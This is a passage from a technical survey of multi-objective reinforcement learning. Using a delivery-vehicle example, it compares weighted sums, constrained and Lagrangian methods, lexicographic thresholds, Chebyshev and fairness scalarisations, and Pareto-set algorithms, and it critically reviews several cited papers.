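As with B, no other deterministic policy dominates the policy worth (10, 2.5), but a mixture of the policies worth (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2) does, because it reaches (10, 4.5). The other three policies are the corners of the front, and almost every weight set selects one of them. Raising w from 0.17 to 0.49 doesn't change which policy is selected, but raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 nearly doubles the first value and cuts the second by three quarters.

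Suppose a user wants (9.5, 5), halfway along the face between the last two corners. To achieve this, the agent should always take a₀ in s₁ and choose evenly between the two actions in s₀. Only w = 1/2 makes this policy optimal, but at that weight the agent scores 7.25 however it mixes the actions in s₀, so an algorithm could return any policy on the face.

Most reinforcement learning algorithms make this worse because they favour deterministic policies. That is harmless with a single reward, where some deterministic policy is always optimal, but it excludes nearly all of this front. At equal weights, a learning error that overestimates the speed of A by only 0.01 will make the vehicle choose A every day. The designer would also have to know the values of the corners to calculate the critical weight.

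The jumps may be smaller in bigger problems. Two states with two actions allow four deterministic policies, but 20 states with four actions allow about a trillion. If many of these are corners of the front and lie close together, a small change of weight may move the agent only a short way along the front. This isn't guaranteed, because one long flat face is enough to produce a large jump.

### Adding a concave term to the reward

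Lu and colleagues propose to round off the flat faces by adding a bonus for randomness to every component of the reward:

new reward vector = R(s, a) + α f(π(s)) × (1, 1, …, 1)

Here π(s) is the list of probabilities with which the policy chooses its actions in state s, and α sets the strength of the bonus. The function f must be strongly concave, so that a mixture of two different lists earns a larger bonus than the two lists earn on average. This breaks the ties along a face in favour of a particular mixture. In their algorithm, f is the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is 0 when the agent is certain to take one action and highest when all actions are equally likely.

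The vehicle shows what the bonus does. Let it choose among A, B and C each morning, and let the weights sum to 1 as usual. The best probabilities are then proportional to exp(weighted value / α), where exp is the exponential function. This gives the following average values for speed and safety:

| Strength α | w = 0.50 | w = 0.51 | w = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any mixture of A and C | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
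| 0.1 | (5.0, 5.0) | (8.8, 1.2) | (10.0, 0.0) |
| 1 | (4.8, 4.8) | (5.3, 4.4) | (8.3, 1.5) |
| 10 | (4.7, 4.7) | (4.7, 4.7) | (5.0, 4.3) |

With α = 1, a change of 0.01 in the weight no longer has a drastic effect on the vehicle's behaviour. But at equal weights the vehicle also chooses B on about 15% of days, although a mix of A and C could do better, so the average falls short of (5, 5). With α = 10, the vehicle chooses almost at random and the weights hardly matter. With α = 0.1, it stays very close to the true front but is again sensitive to small changes in the weights.

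Lu and colleagues prove that with the bonus, every set of strictly positive weights has exactly one best value, which changes continuously with the weights. Every Pareto-optimal value of the modified problem is also the best one for some set of weights. The original front may be some distance from the modified one, and the distance grows with α.

Their algorithm, concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning (CAPQL), trains one policy network that takes the weights as an input. Each training step draws random weights and improves the network for them, so that a user can supply any weights later. Without the bonus, the network has to learn a function with jumps. Lu and colleagues attribute the unstable training of earlier methods to this.

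They tested CAPQL on four simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Humanoid), splitting each robot's usual reward into its components. They compared it with two earlier weighted-sum algorithms, running every method five times. CAPQL achieved the highest weighted returns on all four robots and learned faster. Its results also varied much less between runs than those of a version of the stronger earlier algorithm that, like CAPQL, could use continuous actions. The other versions of the earlier algorithms were limited to five settings per joint, so those comparisons are less informative.

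On Hopper, Lu and colleagues also tried four bonus strengths from 0.02 to 0.8. Stronger bonuses made learning faster and steadier, but final performance dropped at 0.8, as the theory predicts.

These experiments measured the average weighted return over randomly drawn weights. For every set of weights, some corner of the front is optimal, so an algorithm that found only corners could get a perfect score. The results are therefore good evidence that the bonus makes training more reliable, but not good evidence that CAPQL finds the trade-offs between the corners.

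*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) tested coverage on a small problem with four states and two actions, whose rules the algorithms knew in full. The algorithms computed a solution for each of 100 weight sets. Plain weighted sums found only the corners. CAPQL found points between them, but its coverage was biased.

Kubo and colleagues ranked six methods on eight larger benchmark tasks, with 1 as the best rank. CAPQL had an average rank of 4.12 and plain weighted sums 4.25 by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible values the policies dominate. That difference is well within the error. CAPQL did better on how evenly the policies were spaced, at 3.25 against 4.75. This fits the theory fairly well, since the bonus spreads the policies out without necessarily bringing them closer to the true front.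 The researchers were promoting a rival method, though they built both algorithms on the same code.

### Why papers appear to contradict one another

Papers still claim both that weighted sums miss parts of the Pareto front and that they can reach all of it. Each claim is correct under certain assumptions, which the papers don't always state.

| Policies and comparison | Can weighted sums reach every Pareto-optimal value? |
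|---|---|
| Deterministic policies, by average return | Not in general, because the front may have dents |
| Randomising policies, by average return from one starting state or a fixed distribution of them | Yes, but many values may share one weight set |
| Randomising policies, from every starting state at once | Not in general |
| One policy for several environments with different transition probabilities, by average return in each | Yes, if the policy can use memory |
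| Any policies, by the utility of each run | No guarantee if the utility is non-linear |

In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explicitly distinguish the first two rows. They construct an example in which weighted sums miss Pareto-optimal deterministic policies, but accept that weighted sums cover the whole front when policies can randomise. They still object that in some situations the weights give the user little control over which optimal policy they get.

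Starting states matter because it may be possible to improve a policy from one state but not from all states at once. In the two-state example, an agent that chooses evenly between its actions in both states gets (8.25, 5.25) from s₀. It could get (8.9, 5.6) by taking a₀ 60% of the time in s₀ and always in s₁, so no set of weights makes the even policy optimal from s₀. However, that change lowers the second objective for an agent that starts in s₁. Lu and colleagues show that no other policy improves on the even one from both states at once. The even policy is therefore Pareto-optimal under a definition that compares values in all states together, but weighted sums miss it. As the discount factor approaches 1, this definition converges with the one that compares values only from the starting state.

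The result also assumes that all objectives share the same transition probabilities. Grand-Clément considers a designer who needs one policy for two possible environments and treats the return in each as an objective. In one example, an action ends the task in the first environment but leaves the agent where it was in the second. An agent that is still in place after taking that action knows it is in the second environment and can switch to the other action. Always taking the original action gives returns of (1, 0), while taking it once and then switching gives (1, 2). A policy that depends only on the current state can't make this switch, even if it randomises. If policies can use memory, the reachable set is convex again, so suitable weights exist, although some may be zero. Finding the best policy for given weights is then NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all such problems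 efficiently.

The convexity of average returns also doesn't help someone who judges each run separately. If a run's utility is its speed times its safety, B is still better than the coin toss between A and C, but no weighted sum of speed and safety will select B.

It is easy to overlook a result's assumptions when citing it from another paper. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) cites the convexity result to support using weighted sums. It defines the problem over randomising policies, but its policy formula picks the single highest-valued action in each state. Such a deterministic policy can be optimal for any given weights, and the paper's algorithm outperformed CAPQL and many other methods on simulated robots with up to five objectives. But the convexity theorem doesn't guarantee that deterministic policies will reach the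 trade-offs between the corners.

*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) still describes weighted sums as limited to the convex regions of the front. That limit excludes no trade-offs when policies can randomise and are judged by their average returns. Ambadkar and colleagues use weighted sums anyway and attribute much of the poor coverage of the front to the training process. In their measurements, the objectives pulled the network in opposing directions in 36 to 53% of training steps, and adding the objectives together too early cancelled 60 to 65% of the learning signal. Their algorithm processes each objective separately and applies the weights only at the end of each update.

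They also add a term that pushes the agent to change its behaviour in proportion to the change in the weights. An exact maximiser of a weighted sum instead stays at one corner over a range of weights and then jumps to the next. As with CAPQL's bonus, some of the smoother coverage may therefore come from changing what the agent maximises. Still, their broader fronts suggest that weighted sums have often performed worse than they could because of how researchers trained the networks.

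Kubo and colleagues instead use the convexity result to justify moving away from weighted sums. They start from the fact that the reachable set is a polytope and prove that a certain smooth, non-linear utility of the average returns has exactly one best value for each set of strictly positive weights. As long as every weight stays above some fixed minimum, a small change in the weights changes that value by at most a proportional amount. Unlike CAPQL's bonus, this utility does not change the rewards or the Pareto front.

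## What can be used in place of a weighted sum?

Designers who can't get the trade-off they want from weights can choose a policy by another rule. The table applies four such rules to the delivery vehicle. In the third column, the vehicle has only policies A, B and C. In the fourth, it can also mix them, and the operator looks only at average speed and average safety.

| Rule | What the vehicle should do | Only A, B and C | Mixtures, by averages |
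|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Maximise speed with safety of at least 4 | B, (4, 4) | (6, 4) |
| Priorities with a threshold | Bring safety up to 4, or as near as possible, then maximise speed | B, (4, 4) | (6, 4) |
| Chebyshev distance | Minimise the larger shortfall from an ideal (10, 10) | B, (4, 4) | (5, 5) |
| Minimum | Maximise the lower of speed and safety | B, (4, 4) | (5, 5) |

All four rules select B when the vehicle can't mix policies, whereas no weighted sum of speed and safety selects B. The rules differ in what the designer has to specify and in how hard it is to find the best policy.

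### Constraints and Lagrange multipliers

A constrained problem has one objective to maximise and a required level for each of the others:

maximise V₀ subject to V₁ ≥ c₁, V₂ ≥ c₂, …

Here each V is the expected return on one objective and each c is a level that the designer chooses. Suppose the operator wants the highest average speed with an average safety of at least 4. If the vehicle runs A with probability p and C otherwise, its average speed is 10p and its average safety is 10(1 − p). Safety is at least 4 when p is at most 0.6. The best mixture is therefore A on 60% of days and C on 40%, which gives (6, 4).

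The usual way to find such a policy is to move the constraint into the reward:

L = speed + λ × (safety − 4)

L is the Lagrangian, and λ (lambda) is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight of zero or more. The designer doesn't set λ. The algorithm raises it when safety falls short of 4 and lowers it when safety exceeds 4:

new λ = max(0, λ − η × (safety − 4))

where η (eta) is a step size. For a given λ, policy A scores 10 − 4λ, B scores 4 and C scores 6λ. The algorithm is in effect looking for the λ that makes the best of these scores as low as possible. That happens at λ = 1, where A and C both score 6, and 6 is also the speed of the best mixture.

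*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that these two numbers are always equal if policies can randomise, rewards are bounded and at least one policy meets every constraint with room to spare. The proof averages visit counts as described in the previous section. The result is useful because the search for multipliers is a convex problem with only one unknown per constraint, while the search over policies is much larger and not convex. If the vehicle has only A, B and C, the two numbers differ, because the best speed that meets the constraint is then 4 but the lowest best score is still 6.

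*Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) extends the result to deterministic policies when states are continuous and, roughly, no single state has a positive probability. An agent can then take different actions in nearly identical states, which has the same effect as choosing actions at random.

Finding the right multiplier still doesn't guarantee the operator the right policy. At λ = 1, A, C and every mixture of them score 6, so an algorithm could return A, which breaks the constraint. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker example. An agent moves between a base and two regions, and it must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it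 can either stay or return to the base. The optimal policy is to choose between the two available actions with equal probability everywhere. But if both multipliers are below 1, the agent maximises its score by spending half its time at the base. If one is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays forever in the region with the larger multiplier. If both equal 1, every policy gets the same score.

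Their remedy is to train a policy that takes the multipliers as an input, and to keep updating the multipliers while the agent runs. Suppose the vehicle starts with λ = 0 and uses a step size of 0.03. Each day of A raises λ by 0.12 and each day of C lowers it by 0.18, so λ records how far safety has fallen behind. The vehicle runs A for nine days, until λ passes 1, and then repeats a five-day cycle of C, A, C, A, A. The cycle has three days of A in five, so the long-run average is (6, 4).

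Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that an agent run this way meets its constraints in the long run with probability one, and that its main reward comes within a margin of the best possible, with smaller step sizes giving a smaller margin. They tested the method on an agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs met all four requirements. The guarantee does not cover the early part of a run, and the vehicle above has no safety at all for nine days.

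### What constraints cost

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, compare constraints with fixed-weight penalties in deep learning generally. In one test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers, spanning six orders of magnitude, first as penalty weights and then as step sizes for a multiplier. None of the penalty weights hit the target, but 15 of the step sizes did. The classifier was 84% accurate with the multiplier and 74% with the penalty that came closest. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good penalty, but each attempt requires a full training run. In a second test, a network had to set half its parameters to zero. The search for a penalty took seven runs, while a constrained method can do it in one. The constrained runs took 5.2% longer than the penalised ones in the first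 test and 1.6% longer in the second.

A constraint is also easier to check. A given policy either meets "average safety of at least 4" or doesn't, and lowering the 4 visibly relaxes the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight has the same effect but looks like routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues don't recommend constraints for every problem. If the designer prefers more safety to less but has no particular level in mind, a hard limit imposes an arbitrary threshold. Constrained training can also oscillate or diverge, and the methods that reduce oscillation add their own settings. A policy that meets a constraint in training may still violate it in use, though the same is true of policies trained with penalties.

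Some methods do without multipliers. The method in *Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) evaluates the policy at each training step and checks the constraints. If the policy violates one, the next update only corrects that violation. Otherwise, the update improves the other objectives, in a direction chosen to limit the conflict between them. The final policy is chosen at random from those that met the constraints during training. On simulated robots, this method balanced reward and safety better than two earlier ones.

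### When averages are not enough

The mixture averages (6, 4), but its safety is 0 on six days in ten and 10 on the other four. If every trip needs a safety of at least 4, the vehicle can use only B and C, and B is faster.

The ranking also reverses when the function is the minimum. Expected scalarised return applies the minimum to each trip, so B scores 4 and any mixture of A and C scores 0. Scalarised expected return applies it to the averages, so the even mixture scores 5 and beats B. An operator who requires "a minimum of 4" therefore has to say whether that applies to each trip or to the averages.

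*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) deals with limits that apply to each run, such as a fixed supply of fuel. The method records in the state how much of the limit the run has used, and subtracts a penalty from the reward if the run exceeds it. An infinite penalty requires the agent to avoid any chance of exceeding the limit. Other penalties correspond to weaker requirements, such as a cap on the probability of exceeding it.

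A designer can go further and require safety in every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to produce a separate multiplier for each state. Such networks are hard to train because a multiplier that overshoots in one state also shifts the multipliers of similar states, which makes the policy swing back and forth. The paper also adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, to discourage violations while the multipliers are still adjusting. In the paper's experiments, this method was safer and earned higher returns than earlier methods.

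### Strict priorities with thresholds

A designer with several requirements may be unable to meet them all. Thresholded lexicographic ordering says which to give up first. The designer ranks the objectives by importance and gives each one except the last a threshold, beyond which further gains don't count. To compare two policies, take the most important objective and replace any value above its threshold τ (tau) by the threshold itself:

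clipped value = min(V, τ)

If the clipped values differ, the policy with the higher value is preferred. If they are equal, the comparison moves to the next objective, and the last objective is compared without clipping. With safety first and a threshold of 4, A has a clipped safety of 0 while B and C both have 4, so B is preferred because it is faster than C. If the threshold were 12, no policy could reach it. A plain constraint would then have no solution, but this rule would select C as the safest available policy.

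Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a designer can solve such a problem as a series of constrained ones. The designer starts with the most important requirement, then adds the others in order until they can no longer all be met. With K objectives, this takes at most about K constrained problems.

Some methods use slack, which is measured from the best possible result, instead of a fixed threshold. "I need to get there in 30 minutes" is a threshold, and "at most 20% slower than the fastest possible" is a slack. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the slack method as a series of filters. The first filter keeps the policies within a small distance ε₁ of the best on the first objective. From those, the second keeps the ones within ε₂ of the best on the second objective, and so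 on. For the vehicle, a slack of 6 on safety has the same effect as a threshold of 4, because the safest policy scores 10. If a policy with a safety of 12 were added, the minimum under the slack would rise from 4 to 6, but the threshold would not change.

The best-known algorithm is thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. A Q-value is an estimate of the return an agent will get by taking a certain action in a certain state and acting well afterwards. The algorithm learns one Q-value per objective and chooses an action as follows:

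1. Clip the Q-values for the most important objective at its threshold, and keep the actions with the highest clipped value.
2. Do the same with the next objective, using only the actions that remain.
3. When only the last objective is left, take the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

However, the algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best policy. Ordinary Q-learning relies on the best decision in each state being part of the best overall plan, which no longer holds when thresholds are used. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which applied a version of the algorithm to simulated driving, warns that the algorithm suits only problems that tolerate small local imperfections.

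Tercan and Prabhu show that it can fail at a common kind of task, reaching a goal while avoiding damage. Their agent crosses a maze with some bad tiles. The first objective gives a reward only at the goal, and the threshold equals that reward. With discounting, an action reaches the threshold only if it leads straight into the goal. Everywhere else the agent falls short of the threshold, so it pursues only the first objective and walks over the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action reaches the threshold, because the agent could always go to the goal later. The agent then avoids the bad tiles but has no incentive to reach the goal.

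They propose a method that adjusts the whole policy instead. It improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold, using only changes that shouldn't harm the objectives ranked above it. In a maze of the kind just described, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. In another maze, where the first objective was to avoid the bad tiles, 7 of 10 runs met that standard. This is better than an algorithm that cannot solve these tasks at all, but a designer would have to train several times and test each result.

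### Distance to an ideal point

Chebyshev scalarisation starts from an ideal point z, usually the best value the agent could reach on each objective if it ignored the others. For the vehicle this is (10, 10), which no policy reaches. The rule looks at how far a policy falls short on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight and minimises the largest result:

distance = max( w₁ × (z₁ − V₁), w₂ × (z₂ − V₂), … )

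With both weights at 0.5, A and C are each at a distance of 5, and B is at a distance of 3. B is closest for any speed weight between 0.375 and 0.625.

The weights also give finer control when the vehicle can mix policies and the operator looks at averages. For a speed weight of w, the closest mixture of A and C has a speed of 10w and a safety of 10(1 − w). A weight of 0.6 gives (6, 4), and 0.61 gives (6.1, 3.9). A weighted sum would give A at both settings.

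*Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds on a known theorem that a policy minimises the Chebyshev distance for some set of weights exactly when it is weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better on every objective. Minimising this distance can therefore find policies in dents in the front, but it can also return a dominated policy. For example, if the vehicle had a fourth policy worth (4, 6), it would tie with B at equal weights, because both fall 6 short on speed.

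The theorem assumes that the minimum can be found. With neural networks the problem is NP-hard in general, so Hairi and colleagues settle for a Pareto-stationary policy, which no small change can improve on every objective at once. Such a policy may be far from optimal, although every Pareto-optimal policy is Pareto-stationary. Their algorithm learns a separate value estimate for each objective and uses the Chebyshev weights to guide how it combines the updates. The number of samples it needs grows roughly with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, and also depends on the smallest weight. On a large dataset from a video recommendation service, the algorithm did better than the other methods they tried.

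The largest shortfall also makes a poor training signal. It changes abruptly when a different objective becomes the worst, and an improvement anywhere else earns nothing. The smooth version replaces the maximum with

μ × log( exp(w₁(z₁ − V₁)/μ) + exp(w₂(z₂ − V₂)/μ) + … )

where μ (mu) sets the amount of smoothing. Every objective now counts a little, so (4, 6) beats B. When μ is close to 0, the formula is nearly the same as the original. When μ is very large, it ranks policies almost as a weighted sum does, and the ability to reach dents disappears. With equal weights and a choice of A, B and C, the formula still selects B at μ = 5 but prefers A and C at μ = 10.

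In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the smooth version to train agents that allocate a city's resources among competing demands. Their method was the most robust of four on the hardest problems, where rewards were sparse and the front had dents, although one of the others covered more of the front on most problems. Their method still had trouble when the front had gaps as well as dents. The four methods differ in much more than their formula, so the comparison is only indirect evidence for smooth Chebyshev scalarisation itself.

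### Fairness

When each objective is the welfare of a different person or group, maximising a weighted sum can leave one of them with almost nothing if the others gain enough. Maximising the minimum prevents that, but it ignores everyone except the worst-off. It treats outcomes of (4, 4) and (4, 9) as equally good, although the second person is much better off under (4, 9) and the first is no worse off.

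Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a compromise, the generalised Gini welfare function. It sorts the values from lowest to highest and then takes a weighted sum in which the lowest value has the largest weight:

welfare = ω₁ × lowest + ω₂ × second lowest + …, with ω₁ > ω₂ > … > 0

With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, (4, 4) scores 4 and (4, 9) scores 5.5. The score rises whenever someone gains and nobody loses. It also rises when a better-off person gives to a worse-off one, as long as the transfer is smaller than the gap between them, and it stays the same if two people swap outcomes. How strongly the function favors equality depends on the weights. If speed and safety were two people's welfare, A and C would score 3 at these weights and B would win with 4. At 0.55 and 0.45, A and C would score 4.5 and B would lose.

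Siddique and colleagues prove that the fairest policies under such a function are also optimal for some ordinary weighted sum, which lets them adapt existing algorithms. This holds only if the front has no dents. If the vehicle has only A, B and C, for example, B is the fairest policy at weights of 0.7 and 0.3, yet no weighted sum selects it. Siddique and colleagues also show that random policies can be fairer than deterministic ones, and that an agent can be fairer if it remembers what each person has received so far. Of their three algorithms, one learns ordinary policies, one adds the accumulated rewards to the state, and one learns random policies. In tests in three domains, the algorithms gave fairer results than the standard methods.

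### Why the agent needs its past rewards, even after training

If the utility of each run is non-linear, the agent generally needs an augmented state. In the two-step problem from Vamplew and Foale, where the first reward is random and the utility is the smaller total, the agent has to know which reward it got in order to choose the other one. The augmented state supplies this as a running total:

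total before step t = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹rₜ₋₁

Vamplew and Foale were the first to point out that an agent with an augmented state must keep receiving rewards for as long as it is in use, because its policy takes their running total as an input. An ordinary agent needs rewards only while it learns, so the designer can remove the equipment that measures them once the policy is fixed.

That is no problem in a video game or in online trading, but it may be a serious obstacle for a robot. Researchers who train robots to fold clothes, open doors or handle liquids often compute the reward using thermal cameras, motion capture and other sensors that a household robot won't have. Even when the sensors are present, they can fail, and then the agent can't follow its policy even though it can still see its surroundings. The problem doesn't arise in some tasks, for instance when all the reward comes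 at the end of a run, or when the environment has no randomness and a given state always comes with the same total reward.

Vamplew and Foale suggest using a learned model to predict the missing reward vectors from the state, the action and the next state. The model should be fairly easy to train, because the true rewards are available as examples during training.

They show a limit of the model by adding a second option to the first step. The agent can take the random step or a safe one that always leads to a total of (3, 3). With true rewards, it should take the random step and then correct for the result, which gives a utility of 4 every time. But the next state is the same whichever reward the random step produced, so the model predicts the average, (2, 2). An agent that trained on true rewards and then works with the model still takes the random step, but has to guess the second action.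 It is right half the time, for an average utility of 2. An agent that used the model throughout training learns to take the safe step and gets a utility of 3.

Designers who know that rewards will be unavailable later should therefore train with the model from the beginning. That recovers some of the loss, but reaching the utility of 4 requires the true rewards. The loss occurs because the rewards are random and the state does not record them. If the next state showed which reward had occurred, the model could predict it and there would be no loss.

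### Why Q-learning struggles with averages

Memory of past rewards doesn't solve the problem when the utility applies to averages and outcomes depend on chance. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) studied this in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, using a small task called Space Traders. A ship flies from planet A to planet B and back. On each leg it can take a slow indirect route that always succeeds, a faster direct route that succeeds nine times in ten, or a teleporter that is faster still but riskier. The agent should minimise the average time while succeeding on at least 88% of missions.

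The best deterministic policy is to fly direct out and indirect back, which succeeds 90% of the time. Q-learning can't find it reliably because it chooses each action based on the current situation. On reaching planet B, the agent compares routes home and finds that the direct one succeeds 90% of the time, which is enough. It ignores the missions that failed before reaching B. Flying direct both ways succeeds only 81% of the time, so the agent learns to avoid the direct route out. It ends up flying indirect out and direct back, which is equally safe but slower. The running total doesn't help, because every ship that reaches B has the same success total, 0.

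In 20 training runs, the standard algorithm found the best policy once. When Ding and colleagues gradually reduced the learning rate, which makes the estimates steadier, it settled on the same inferior policy all 20 times. They then tried three repairs, again with a falling learning rate:

- Subtracting 1 for every failed mission gave the agent some information about earlier risks, and all 20 runs succeeded. When they added one more state between the departure and the possible failure, all 20 failed.
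- Keeping statistics on all missions, including those that never reached B, also worked in all 20 runs. When they swapped the time costs of the two legs, it failed in all 20.
- Making the agent commit to a complete policy before departure worked in all but one run across every version of the task. But the agent has to try every policy. Space Traders has nine, and the number grows exponentially with the number of states.

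Thresholds also magnify small estimation errors. Ding and colleagues give the example of two actions worth (10, 5) and (8.5, 6), where the utility is the second value if the first exceeds 8.8, and the second value minus 100 otherwise. (They print the threshold as 0.88, evidently a slip.) If the agent overestimates the first value of the second action by 0.5, it will judge that action to be worth 6 and prefer it to the first action, which is worth 5, even though the second action's true utility is −94. With a single reward or a weighted sum, an error of that kind can never reduce the utility of the agent's choice by more than the size of the error.

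In Space Traders, a few lucky missions in a row were enough to lift a bad policy briefly above the threshold. With a constant learning rate, even agents that committed to complete policies often finished training on the wrong one.

This is one tiny task with one kind of utility, and Ding and colleagues chose it because earlier work had shown that Q-learning fails on it. It still shows that Q-learning can fail in a problem with only two decisions, and neural networks would add errors of their own. They recommend trying methods that adjust the policy as a whole, as Tercan and Prabhu do. They also note that the difficulty largely disappears if the operator accepts random policies, because a suitable mixture of policies found with weighted sums is then enough.

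## How are whole sets of trade-offs computed, and at what cost?

An operator who doesn't yet know how much speed to give up for more safety can compute many policies and choose among them later. Researchers do this by training a separate policy for each set of weights, by storing sets of value vectors during learning, or by training one network that takes the weights as an input. If they know the rules of the environment exactly, they can also calculate the Pareto front itself.

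### One policy per weight set

The simplest method is to choose a grid of weight sets, run an ordinary algorithm once for each and discard the dominated results. Any algorithm for scalar rewards will do, and the runs can take place in parallel. But the grid grows quickly with the number of objectives:

| Objectives | Weight sets in steps of 0.1 | Weight sets in steps of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 101 |
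| 3 | 66 | 5,151 |
| 5 | 1,001 | about 4.6 million |
| 9 | 43,758 | about 352 billion |

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, estimate steeper growth, with 100 points along each of n objectives requiring 100ⁿ samples. This overstates the number of weight sets, because the weights must sum to 1, but a fine grid over many objectives is impractical even with the lower count.

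Many of these runs are also redundant, because a range of weight sets often selects the same policy. Optimistic linear support avoids most of this redundancy by choosing each new weight set where it could improve on the existing policies the most. For example, in the two-state problem from Lu and colleagues, the best policy is worth (4, 8.5) with all the weight on the second objective and (12.5, 2) with all the weight on the first. These two policies tie at 6.55 when the first objective has a weight of about 0.43, so the next run uses that weight and finds the policy worth (6.5, 8), which scores 7.35. The new policy ties with its neighbours at weights of 1/6 and 1/2. Runs at those two weights find nothing better, so the search ends after five runs.

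A grid of 11 weight sets finds the same three policies but can't show that none is missing. Optimistic linear support can show this if every run finds the true optimum, which neural networks don't guarantee. Like any method based on weighted sums, it finds only the corners of the front.

### Storing sets of value vectors

Pareto Q-learning, which Kristof Van Moffaert and Ann Nowé introduced in 2014, finds many policies in a single run and needs no weights. Ordinary Q-learning stores one number for each action in each state. Pareto Q-learning stores a set of vectors, one for each trade-off that the agent could still achieve after taking the action. If the environment involves no chance, the rule is:

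set for an action = immediate reward + γ × (undominated vectors available from the next state)

Suppose that turning into a street gives the vehicle an immediate reward of (1, −1), that γ = 1, and that the vehicle can then collect (9, 1), (3, 5) or (3, 4) on the rest of its route. The algorithm drops (3, 4), which (3, 5) dominates, and adds that immediate reward to the other two. It stores (10, 0) and (4, 4) for this turn.

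To use the result, the operator picks a vector, say (4, 4). The vehicle takes the action whose set contains that vector, subtracts the reward it receives, and looks for the remainder, (3, 5), in the sets for the next state. It repeats this until the end of the route. The algorithm can handle concave parts of the front because it compares vectors by Pareto dominance and never adds their components.

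The drawback is that this takes a lot of memory and computation. Every action in every state needs its own set of vectors, and the sets can grow large. Random outcomes make this worse, because a plan has to specify what the agent will aim for in each state it might reach. If an action can lead to three states with ten vectors each, there are 1,000 combinations to check.

### Hypervolume and expected utility

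Researchers usually compare these methods by the hypervolume of the set of policies each one finds. They first choose a reference point that is worse than the outcomes they care about. The hypervolume is the size of the region containing every point that is at least as good as the reference point and that some policy in the set matches or beats on every objective. With two objectives, it is an area.

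How much a policy adds to a set's hypervolume depends heavily on the reference point. Measured from (−10, −10), policies A and C together have a hypervolume of 300, and adding B raises it to 316, so B contributes about 5% of the total. Measured from (0, 0), A and C have a hypervolume of 0, and adding B raises it to 16, so B contributes the entire total.

Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, criticise hypervolume for depending on each objective's units and favouring objectives with large numbers. Units matter less within one task, where changing them multiplies every method's score by the same factor if the reference point is converted too, but they distort comparisons and averages across tasks. Teoh and colleagues therefore rescale each objective to run from 0 to 1 before measuring hypervolume.

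Expected utility is the average weighted value that users get when their weights are drawn at random. If all speed weights from 0 to 1 are equally likely, A and C together have an expected utility of 7.5. Adding B leaves this at 7.5 because no weighted sum selects B. Policies that only a non-linear utility would choose therefore don't raise the usual version of this measure. The measure can also hide very poor results for a few users with unusual weights, and an objective with large numerical values dominates it.

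### Scalarised and Pareto methods compared

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared Pareto Q-learning with Q-learning that used either weighted sums or Chebyshev distances. Their main test was Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid in which a submarine searches for treasure. More valuable treasures lie farther away, and each step carries a penalty of 1. Their version has ten Pareto-optimal solutions, and its Pareto front curves inward between the two extremes.

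They trained the two scalarised methods separately for 11 weight sets, with 400,000 steps per weight set, and averaged all results over ten trials.

| Method | Solutions found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev distances | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 |

Pareto Q-learning also converged sooner, after about 60,000 steps, compared with 150,000 for the others. Weighted sums found only the nearest and farthest treasures. More weight sets would not have helped, because the other eight solutions lie in the dent. Chebyshev distances can select solutions in a dent, but Shah and Jeewa applied them to one action at a time, and Q-learning with a non-linear utility isn't guaranteed to find the best policy.

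By hypervolume, however, the weighted sums reach 97% of the true front's score with only two of its ten solutions. The score is this high because of the reference point, which Shah and Jeewa took from a public discussion of the benchmark and which assumes a total step penalty of 50. At their discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 1 per step can never add up to more than 10. Most of the measured area therefore corresponds to penalties larger than the submarine could ever incur, and the farthest treasure alone covers about 96% of the total. With the reference point at a penalty of 10, the same two solutions would cover about 58%.

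The other test, Four-Room, has three objectives and far more states. Pareto Q-learning could not run on it because there were too many state-action pairs to store. The scalarised methods used 64 weight sets at 800,000 steps each, or about 51 million steps per trial. In the results table, weighted sums found 12 solutions and Chebyshev distances found 9, though the text gives 14 and 11. Weighted sums also had a higher hypervolume, 71 compared with 49.

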